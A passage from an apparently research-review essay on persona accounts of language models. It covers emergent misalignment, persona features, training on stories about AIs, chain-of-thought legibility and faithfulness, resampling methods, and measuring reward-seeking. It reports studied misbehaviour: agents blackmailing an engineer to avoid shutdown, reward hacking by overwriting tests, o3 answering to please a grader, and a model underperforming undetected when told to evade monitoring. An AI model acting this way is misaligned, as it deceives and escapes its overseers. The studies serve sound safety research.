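The meaning of the prompt therefore matters, but the explanation need not involve characters. Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training response less surprising, so there is less pressure on the network to change. In imitation training, the penalty for a token is already small if the model gives it a high probability. This explanation fits the Spanish experiment without assuming that the model infers who is speaking. Inoculation is good evidence that what a model learns from a response depends on how likely the prompt made that response, but weaker evidence that the model is learning about a character.

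Inoculation also leaves some of the misalignment in place. Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies that seemed to work had confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% when told to answer as a Python string |
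| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.41% with the same instruction |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |

The last row weakens the evidence from the control with legitimate requests, though GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test. Both mixed results suggest that training can give a model different characters for different contexts, since a single, consistent Assistant would not become malicious because a user asked for a Python string.

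The cues can even contradict the original instruction. One dataset contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless answers, in a distinctive format, that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked its name in that format, GPT-4.1 inferred the character from these small clues and identified itself as Hitler in 31% of responses. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs. But restoring the sentence brought the rate close to 100%, as did loosely similar prompts in some runs. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also caused many such responses, although a human reader would take it as evidence against an unexpected character. The network evidently responded here to the wording more than to its meaning, as we would expect from the simpler rival explanation.

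Two features of reasoning training seem to reduce conditional misalignment: learning from examples the model wrote itself and including written reasoning in the training data. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from its own examples, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's examples. Prompts with similar wording had no effect on the model that had learned from its own examples. But Dubiński and colleagues tested these features only in imitation training, so their results do not show how much conditional misalignment remains after reinforcement learning.

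### Characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity on its pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after training on bad advice, and steered the model with each one. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

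The strongest of the ten features, the "toxic persona" feature, activates on speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. It also activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) that use role-play. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the test detected any misalignment. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, and some of these were more active after training on the cartoonish advice.

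In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination, which suggests that ordinary human writing is one source of the malicious character.

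The search method somewhat favours this conclusion. Wang and colleagues used pretraining data because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining, so their autoencoder was unlikely to reveal a concept that first appeared later. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that features carried over from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret. The steering results are more convincing because they show that the features affect behaviour, even if the misalignment may also have other sources.

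Similar evidence exists for the Assistant itself. The Assistant Axis, the direction Lu and colleagues used to push models away from the Assistant, lies close to the main direction of variation across 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions of variation were nearly identical in the base and post-trained models when both processed the same responses. Steering base models towards the Assistant end of the axis favours helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. So post-training appears to have placed the Assistant within a range of characters that already existed. However, Gemma 2 is not a reasoning model, and long reinforcement learning could change this arrangement.

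### Prediction and later explanation

A serious objection is that nobody used the simulator view to predict emergent misalignment, as even the view's committed defenders concede. janus's essay had been public for more than two years when Betley and colleagues published their result, and the character explanation came only after the effect was found. The team knew of the essay's ideas and was still surprised, as were most of the alignment researchers they asked.

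Defenders of the simulator view reply that a theory can have consequences nobody has worked out, and that Betley's team was not trying to apply this one. The reply has some force. Suppose that in 2024 someone reasoning carefully from the simulator view would have put the probability of broad misalignment at 20%, and someone reasoning from the simpler rival would have put it at 2%. The result would then favour the simulator view by ten to one, even though both people expected something else. But nobody wrote down the 20% estimate. Someone using the simulator view could also have reasonably guessed that the insecure code came from a careless programmer or a teacher of computer security, and neither guess would have led them to predict that the model would praise Nazis.

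The better test is to design training based on the idea and see whether that training works in situations its data doesn't cover. Several teams have now tried this.

### Writing about good and bad AIs

If the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, then texts about AI systems should affect how it behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch. One version used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations acting badly in one version and well in the other.

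In the test, each model had to choose, as an AI assistant, between an aligned and a misaligned action. One set of questions was based on articles and the other on textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations from the article set only. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
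| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Added texts about misaligned AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Added texts about aligned AIs | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and the effect extended to situations the documents did not cover. It also persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training.

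Contrary to the simple prediction, the model with added texts about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model with ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. If so, a character's frequency in pretraining is a poor guide to its influence on the final Assistant. The models in the experiment differed from present-day agents because they were small, were tested on two-option questions, and had no reinforcement learning on reasoning during post-training. The added texts also did not protect against emergent misalignment.

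An earlier Anthropic experiment suggests more caution about how much survives post-training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude cheats for reward but contained no demonstrations of cheating. In the largest model, documents describing a Claude that cheats raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents describing one that never cheats lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic post-training then removed the increase in the most serious behaviour, overwriting the tests that grade a program. Smaller differences often remained in milder behaviours, such as agreeing with a user's politics.

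### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic has since used the idea to correct a failure in its own models. In an invented scenario, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The paper argues that in an unfamiliar agentic setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

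If this diagnosis is right, better stories should help even if they have nothing to do with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on fiction about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

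They also compared ways of training on conversations, using the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar situations, with good actions and ethical reasons | about 3% |
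| The same method at larger scale (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The data that most resembled the tests did little until the responses also explained why the action was right. Under the simpler rival explanation, this data should have worked best, since it rewarded almost exactly the desired behaviour. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it, yet training on this data matched the larger dataset's results with one twenty-eighth of the tokens and did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

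Careful writing may have contributed to the result, along with the statement of reasons. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit the constitution more closely, and leaving out that step raised the misalignment rate to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when reward and character conflict.

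### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI has tested the same idea with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues cite emergent misalignment and the persona selection model as reasons to expect good behaviour to spread as bad behaviour does. They wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations, and trained a comparison model for just as long on the usual data alone.

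The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. A version trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on coding tasks that can't be solved honestly.

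Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a control that kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. They found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, so the subject matter alone was not enough. The simpler explanation could still hold, because admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis and admitting that a coding task is impossible may be closely related behaviours. But the more distant the behaviours it treats as related, the less this explanation differs from one based on character.

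The training also seemed to make the model harder to corrupt. After finetuning on bad medical advice, a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on a general test of alignment, while the model trained on beneficial traits lost only 0.08. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that this comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, which might make any established behaviour harder to change.

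Their data also suggests that a model's traits are only weakly related. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.11. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. If each model had one character that was good or bad throughout, the correlations should be much higher. A reasoning model's honesty in one setting is therefore some reason to expect honesty in another, but researchers still need to test it there.

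## Reading and resampling written reasoning

When researchers want to know why a reasoning model did something, they usually start with its chain of thought. This relies on the third intuition, that written reasoning reads as human-like text.

### Why the wording can drift

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of thought in clear English and a jumble of fragments receive the same reward if both end in the right answer, so the reward neither helps preserve the English nor encourages the jumble.

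The ideal result of training with a KL penalty suggests how much drift to expect. Suppose the starting model writes plain chains 99.9% of the time and odd ones 0.1%. If both kinds are right equally often, training multiplies the weight of each by the same factor, and the odd ones stay at 0.1%. If the odd chains are right 60% of the time and the plain ones 50%, the odds of an odd chain rise by a factor of at most 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so an odd style would need a very large advantage in accuracy to take over.

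In practice, training can make a word more common even if it never helped the model succeed. The algorithm strengthens every token of a successful answer, so a stray word that happens to occur in several successes becomes more likely. It then occurs in more of the later successes and is strengthened again. Length penalties, which developers commonly use, also favour clipped phrases.

Several things keep the wording near ordinary language. The model first learns from text mostly written for people to read, a KL penalty discourages unlikely wording, and training may end before many small changes accumulate. Developers can also train for readability directly. DeepSeek had R1 imitate readable reasoning because R1-Zero, which was trained only by reinforcement learning after pretraining, often wrote reasoning that was hard to read.

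*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tests these pressures by training small models derived from R1 on mathematics while varying the sampling temperature, the KL penalty and the length budget. Several runs, especially those at high temperature, produced accurate answers after reasoning that contained nonsensical tokens, so accuracy doesn't require readable text throughout. But sampling at a high temperature itself inserts unlikely tokens, so these models may have learned to ignore noise in their own writing rather than to reason with it.

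### Reasoning that resembles conversation

Training on accuracy can also make reasoning more like human speech. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, with chat models built on the same base models. A judge model looked for features of conversation in the models' reasoning on 8,262 problems. With length held constant, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to pose a question and then answer it, 21 points more likely to shift perspective, and 19 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. The differences were larger for QwQ-32B.

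On one chemistry problem, R1 interrupted itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene". V3 worked through the same problem without interrupting itself and gave a wrong answer, which it called "a reasonable estimate".

Kim and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a small base model with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting, yet the model's reasoning came to include more self-questioning and more changes of perspective. Models first trained to imitate dialogue-like reasoning improved faster during reinforcement learning than models first trained to imitate a monologue.

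From this they conclude that reasoning models simulate a group of people with different personalities and expertise. The results better support the more modest claim that reward can favour conversational habits. One person working alone also asks questions and raises objections, so the text need not contain several characters. V3's training may also have favoured tidy explanations, which would explain part of the difference. The Countdown result is harder to explain that way, and it is evidence against the idea that rewarding only accuracy always makes reasoning less human.

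### Unreadable reasoning in R1

The best-known evidence of illegible reasoning outside OpenAI turned out to depend on which company hosted the model. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) ran R1 three times on each of 100 questions from GPQA Diamond and had GPT-4o score the reasoning for illegibility. Some of the reasoning consisted of unrelated words and broken fragments. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the code through another hosting company and published the results as *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

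| R1 on the same 100 questions | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Incorrect answers where the original reasoning was least legible | 78% | 48% |

No chain from the second host scored above 5. Both hosts apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so the most likely explanation is a faulty setup at the first host. Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

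Jose also fairly objected that illegible reasoning might help a model reach the right answer even if legible reasoning would help more, and nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had not tested this. Still, the original figures are weaker evidence that R1 had drifted far from English, because they partly reflected the server running the model. The April 2026 post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and limits to using a language model as the judge.

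### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI runs o3 itself, so a badly configured outside host can't explain strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which can appear in the middle of the model's reasoning. The model also often uses the words "vantage", "marinade" and "overshadow". In its reasoning on science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in web text, according to a comment on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours*. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast with the Apollo Research scientist Bronson Schoen, reports that such words became more common during training. They increased faster on science questions than on safety tests, so they aren't just a reaction to being tested.

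Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked o3's use of several terms during part of its reinforcement learning. Early on, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the task's story that might be monitoring or scoring it. Finding these terms took extensive manual review. Such shifts are arguably worse for a reader than gibberish because they are harder to notice when a word like "scoreboard" seems to have its ordinary meaning.

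The repeated strings seem to have a different origin. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher on the OpenAI study attributes them almost entirely to the safety training that followed reinforcement learning for capabilities. Before the safety training, the reasoning was clipped and ungrammatical, as in "using code to compute is parted of conversation", but it did not loop. If this is right, o3's strangest passages are weak evidence of how rewarding answers changes language. The changes of meaning are better evidence because they arose during the reinforcement learning for capabilities.

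Whether such drift is the normal result is still disputed. Those who think so cite R1-Zero and o3, and argue that other companies' models stay readable because developers trained on the reasoning directly or started from an earlier model's readable reasoning. Their opponents reply that Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and many other models write something much closer to ordinary English, and that some of them probably had more reinforcement learning than o3. They also make the strong objection that if every readable model can be explained by hidden countermeasures, no observation could count against the drift view. Readable models show that heavy reinforcement learning doesn't always produce o3's style, but without their training records nobody can tell what prevented it.

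### Newer models

Later measurements don't show models moving steadily toward a private language. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* quote Apollo's figures from the system card for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Tokens in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of that model's reasoning, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, so a reader with a dictionary could follow many of them. They were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops.

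In June 2026, Anthropic said that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 was denser and contained more jargon than that of earlier models. It also reported that the model did not always put its awareness of being evaluated into words.

Omission is also the main problem in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. The news site The Stack quotes the company as saying that Astra more often produces "empty or nearly empty" chains of thought, which accompanies its greater ability to do tasks without writing out the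 steps.

An empty chain of thought leaves nothing to read, though it isn't illegible. The third intuition may still be right about the words Astra does write but be less useful for this model, because more of its reasoning is unwritten. The evasion results come mostly from tests in which the model was asked to attempt evasion, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

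### Does drift refute persona selection?

The essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* uses drift to argue against the persona selection model. It imagines a network that has learned to predict three people: rude Larry, careful Bob and helpful Alice. Training the network to imitate good replies makes it write more like Bob and Alice. If reinforcement learning had the same effect, the network's reasoning should still sound like one of the three. But under strong reinforcement learning, the reasoning can become less readable and less faithful, unlike anything the three would write. The essay concludes that training is then no longer choosing among characters but finding whatever earns reward.

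One reply is that most of the reasoning researchers can see is still readable. The essay's argument is about what happens under enough pressure, and current training may not apply enough. But this reply depends on how representative the visible reasoning is, and OpenAI has published few transcripts from its recent models.

Another reply is that a model may treat its reasoning as private working rather than as the Assistant's speech. People's notes to themselves are full of dropped words and personal abbreviations, and nobody infers from them that the writer has no character. One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* compares o3's reasoning before safety training to notes typed on a phone, which almost nobody but their owner would understand. If so, the reasoning should look like shorthand while the final answer stays in normal prose. Much of o3's clipped style fits this account, but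 "disclaim disclaim" doesn't, because there is no reason to repeat a word in shorthand.

The second reply also has a drawback, because it defends the persona selection model by narrowing its scope. An agent makes many of its decisions in its reasoning, so if the reasoning doesn't belong to the Assistant, knowing the Assistant's character is less help in predicting those decisions.

The drift argument refutes a strict version of the persona account, in which reinforcement learning only selects among existing characters. It doesn't show that character has stopped mattering, because a model could develop strange shorthand and still carry traits from one situation to another. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A direct test would be to take checkpoints from one long training run, measure how odd the reasoning had become at each, and finetune each on a narrow bad habit.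 If the habit spread less to unrelated behaviour at checkpoints with odder reasoning, the essay would be right that the persona account breaks down.

### Readable reasoning that misreports

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn that written rationales can mislead even when they seem transparent. To test faithfulness, researchers often add a hint to a question and check whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it.

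Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", which always favoured a wrong option. They ran a 14-billion-parameter model derived from R1 100 times on each question with the hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs that gave the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

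To find where the hint had acted, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn. They gave the model the original question without the hint, followed by the part of the chain before the cut, and had it finish the chain 100 times. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so the hint seems to have made it less likely to reconsider.

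Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The model reasoned with a slight bias in what it recalled and when it stopped to check. It was not simply justifying an answer it had already chosen, since hints usually fail to change the answer. A monitor looking for a lie in such a chain may find none, because every sentence is plausible by itself.

The researchers found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They varied only the name and email on each résumé to suggest, for example, a Black woman or a White man. Models almost never mention race or sex as a reason in such tests. But the names changed how often the model made particular remarks, such as calling an applicant overqualified, and on average these remarks accounted statistically for 77.5% of the names' effect on its decisions. Someone could therefore see part of the bias in the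 reasoning, but only by comparing hundreds of chains.

### Resampling, step by step

Resampling puts the fourth intuition, that any output is one draw from many, to use by measuring what a given sentence does to the answers that follow it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this as follows:

1. Keep the chain of thought up to and including the chosen sentence, draw 100 continuations and record the final answers.
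2. Cut the chain just before that sentence and draw 100 more. Each of these begins with a newly written sentence in place of the old one.
3. Set aside the new continuations that begin with a sentence close in meaning to the original. A second network measures the similarity.
4. Compare the answers from the first step with those that remain.

Suppose the chosen sentence is a decision to check the result by another method. With the sentence, 80 of 100 continuations reach the correct answer, compared with 55 of 100 without it, which suggests an effect of 25 percentage points. But 50 of the continuations without the sentence begin with the same decision in different words, and 40 of those are correct. Only 15 of the other 50 are correct. The fair comparison is therefore between 80% with the idea and 30% without it, a difference of 50 points.

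Bogdan and colleagues express the difference as a KL divergence, the same kind of quantity as the training penalty. In the example it is

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58

The unfiltered comparison gives about 0.16, where two identical sets of answers would give zero. With samples of this size, the standard error of the 50-point difference is about 8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A 5-point difference between two sets of 100 would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

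### Which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than recalled facts or calculations did. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. It underrates plans that help only after the model has carried them out.

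In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped in sentence 13, when the model set out to convert the number to decimal. It eventually got 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits, and traced the conflict with 20 to its mistake about leading zeros. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 would not have revealed that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet converted anything.

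This result partly supports the third intuition too. A person reading the solution would probably pick out the change of plan as the turning point, so the ordinary meaning of the text was a good guide to its function. The evidence covers only 20 mathematics solutions by one main model.

The ordinary meaning of the written reasoning was a poor guide in the invented scenario where an AI agent can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning of four models in this scenario. The reasoning sometimes included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which looks like a confession of motive.

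Removing such a sentence once may not be enough, because the model can express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea stopped reappearing, and called the number of attempts its resilience. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, the fewest of any category. They also barely affected the decision, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no choice made 80% of the time, 0.002 would correspond to a change of about 2.5 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

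So someone who read one transcript and quoted the line about survival would probably have picked the wrong cause. The models may still have had a drive to preserve themselves, since a motive can affect behavior without being written down. Macar and colleagues report only that they found no evidence of one. Schoen makes a broader point on The Cognitive Revolution, that a model's stated reason often fits several incompatible explanations of its behavior.

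### Why inserting a sentence is different

Earlier studies often tested reasoning by writing a new sentence into it by hand. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. Each method was meant to add an idea that might deter the model, such as doubt or an ethical concern. In one condition they wrote the sentence themselves, and in others they copied it from another model or from the same model in a different context. For resampling, they had the model generate many versions of the next sentence at that point and kept those that expressed the idea.

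The inserted sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail on average, while the resampled ones changed it much more and sometimes eliminated it. Inserted sentences often fit badly with the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or soon returned to its earlier plan. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of hand-written sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones.

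Hand-written sentences led to a change of plan in the next few lines almost as often as resampled ones (64.7% versus 67.4% of the time), so the larger difference is in whether the change lasts. A resampled sentence may also contain more than the intended idea. A model that writes a doubt in its own words might add an alternative plan in the same sentence, and that plan could prevent the blackmail. Comparing sentences with matched content would help to separate the effect of such additions from the effect of the model's own wording.

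This would not surprise people who worked with base models. A sentence that doesn't fit its document is weak evidence about what comes next, or is evidence that the document contains an interruption. The result suggests that text a reasoning model would plausibly write itself influences it more than text someone pasted in.

### Branching and the loss of variety

Resampling is the same operation as branching a base model with Loom, plus counts and a comparison group. It works for both base and reasoning-trained models because a standard language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far. Restoring the text up to a certain point therefore restores everything that can affect the continuation, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

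The method is less informative when the continuations are nearly all alike, which reinforcement learning tends to cause. In the ideal formula, the proportions among correct answers stay fixed, but actual training works from samples. In a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each way of solving a problem, a training step on average raises the score of each correct method in proportion to how often the model uses it. If algebra is 19 times as common as a geometric shortcut, its score rises by 19 times as much, and its lead grows even though both methods earn full reward. A KL penalty counteracts this, but many training runs use a weak one or none. The sharp drop in different openings that Zhang and colleagues measured after training shows how much variety can be lost.

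Contrary to the fourth intuition, then, a single sample is nearly enough for many easy tasks. Both resampling studies avoided such cases. Bogdan and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems to find ones it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and ignored the part of each solution after which at least 98% of the continuations gave the same answer. Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B for the résumé test because its decisions varied, and used eight prompts on which its answer was yes about 46% of the time on average. The two studies show that a single sample can mislead when outcomes vary, but they don't measure how often outcomes vary in ordinary use.

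Low variety is also a reason to draw more samples when looking for rare bad behaviour. If a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a researcher who samples 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

Access is another limit. Anyone can sample whole responses from a commercial model, but resampling from partway through a response requires an interface that accepts the first part as input, and Anthropic's interface no longer does this for recent models. Outside researchers therefore mostly have to use open models.

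### Long agent runs

Compute limits resampling even without tools. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. Drawing 100 continuations at every sentence of an average solution takes 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens. For this reason, Macar and colleagues regard the method as better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. On the résumés, they reduced the compute by drawing a single continuation at each sentence and averaging over similar sentences from many chains.

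Resampling takes much more compute for agents. Sampling 100 continuations from each step of a 300-step run takes about as much compute as 15,000 full runs, since the average continuation covers half of the original. The researcher also needs to restore the whole environment as well as the text, which requires a saved copy at every step where a continuation starts, because the agent may have edited files or sent an email, and a website may have changed since the first run.

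A researcher can use binary search to find where failure became likely with fewer samples. They first resample from the middle of the run. If failure was already likely there, they next resample from halfway through the earlier part, and otherwise from halfway through the later part. A run of 300 steps needs about nine resampling points, or 180 continuations at 20 each. This works if the chance of failure rises only once. In the binary-digits problem it rose and then fell, and the search could miss such a recovery. Resampling only the agent's next action at a suspicious step, without carrying it out, takes even less compute. It shows whether the choice was typical but not what it would have led to.

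## Behaviour aimed at the grader

Reasoning and agent training can favour an output for its consequences, because a grader (the program or model that scores each output) determines which behaviour becomes more likely. The argument that a base model's aims belong to its characters holds only if training cannot do this. Working out what the grader will check helps on almost every task, so training could give the network an aim that no character supplied. The case against transfer is therefore strongest for the fifth intuition.

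### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor that watches a model in use. A model can score well without being a reward-seeker. In 2016, for example, a game-playing program with no concept of a grader learned to drive a boat in circles and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race.

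Reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, can occur without reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip", which it may do out of habit, without considering what produces its reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well.

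In one of the team's tests, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

What a model writes about graders is an unreliable measure of whether its behaviour is aimed at them. A model can discuss the grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader that it never writes down. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A model can be aware of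 a grader without trying to please it, so a proper measurement has to show that the model would act differently if it believed something else about the grader.

### Changing what a model believes

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is the obvious way to change a model's belief about what the grader rewards, but capable models tend to suspect a trick. When a prompt gave GPT-5.5 conflicting grader and user preferences, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the user's style. Both an honest assistant and a reward-seeker that expected the real grader to reward loyalty to users would do the same.

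Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning. They trained models on invented memos, articles and textbooks that described what various parties prefer. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, because the model could then have simply imitated it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two coding styles that exclude each other, such as double and single quotation marks, and two parties, such as the grader and the developer.
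2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards double quotes and the developer wants single quotes.
3. Train a second copy on documents that state the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses double quotes.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a style, ¬f its opposite, G the grader and D the developer or another rival party. The first term is the rate of style f in the copy that believes the grader prefers f, and the second is the rate in the copy with the opposite beliefs. If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points, which means the model favours the grader's preference. The gap is zero if neither party's preference affects the model's style, and negative if the model favours the developer's preference.

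The documents need a second party because a model may assume that one party shares another's preference. In an early version, the documents gave only one party's preference. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from them that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model that learned only the grader's preference could likewise infer that users share it. When the documents state that the two disagree, following the grader cannot be mistaken for serving the user.

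The method depends on a kind of learning familiar from base models, in which the network picks up a claim from ordinary-looking documents and then acts on its implications in a task that never mentions it. This evidence against one part of the simulator view therefore relies on the lasting influence of pretraining-style text. That reliance is also a weakness, since a more capable model might recognise the belief as planted. Even current models often fail to recall the documents during complex tasks, so a small gap could mean poor recall rather than little reward-seeking.

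### The rise over an o3 training run

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from one of o3's reinforcement learning runs, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU regulation as a control. For this, they finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and compared them on 14 coding tests.

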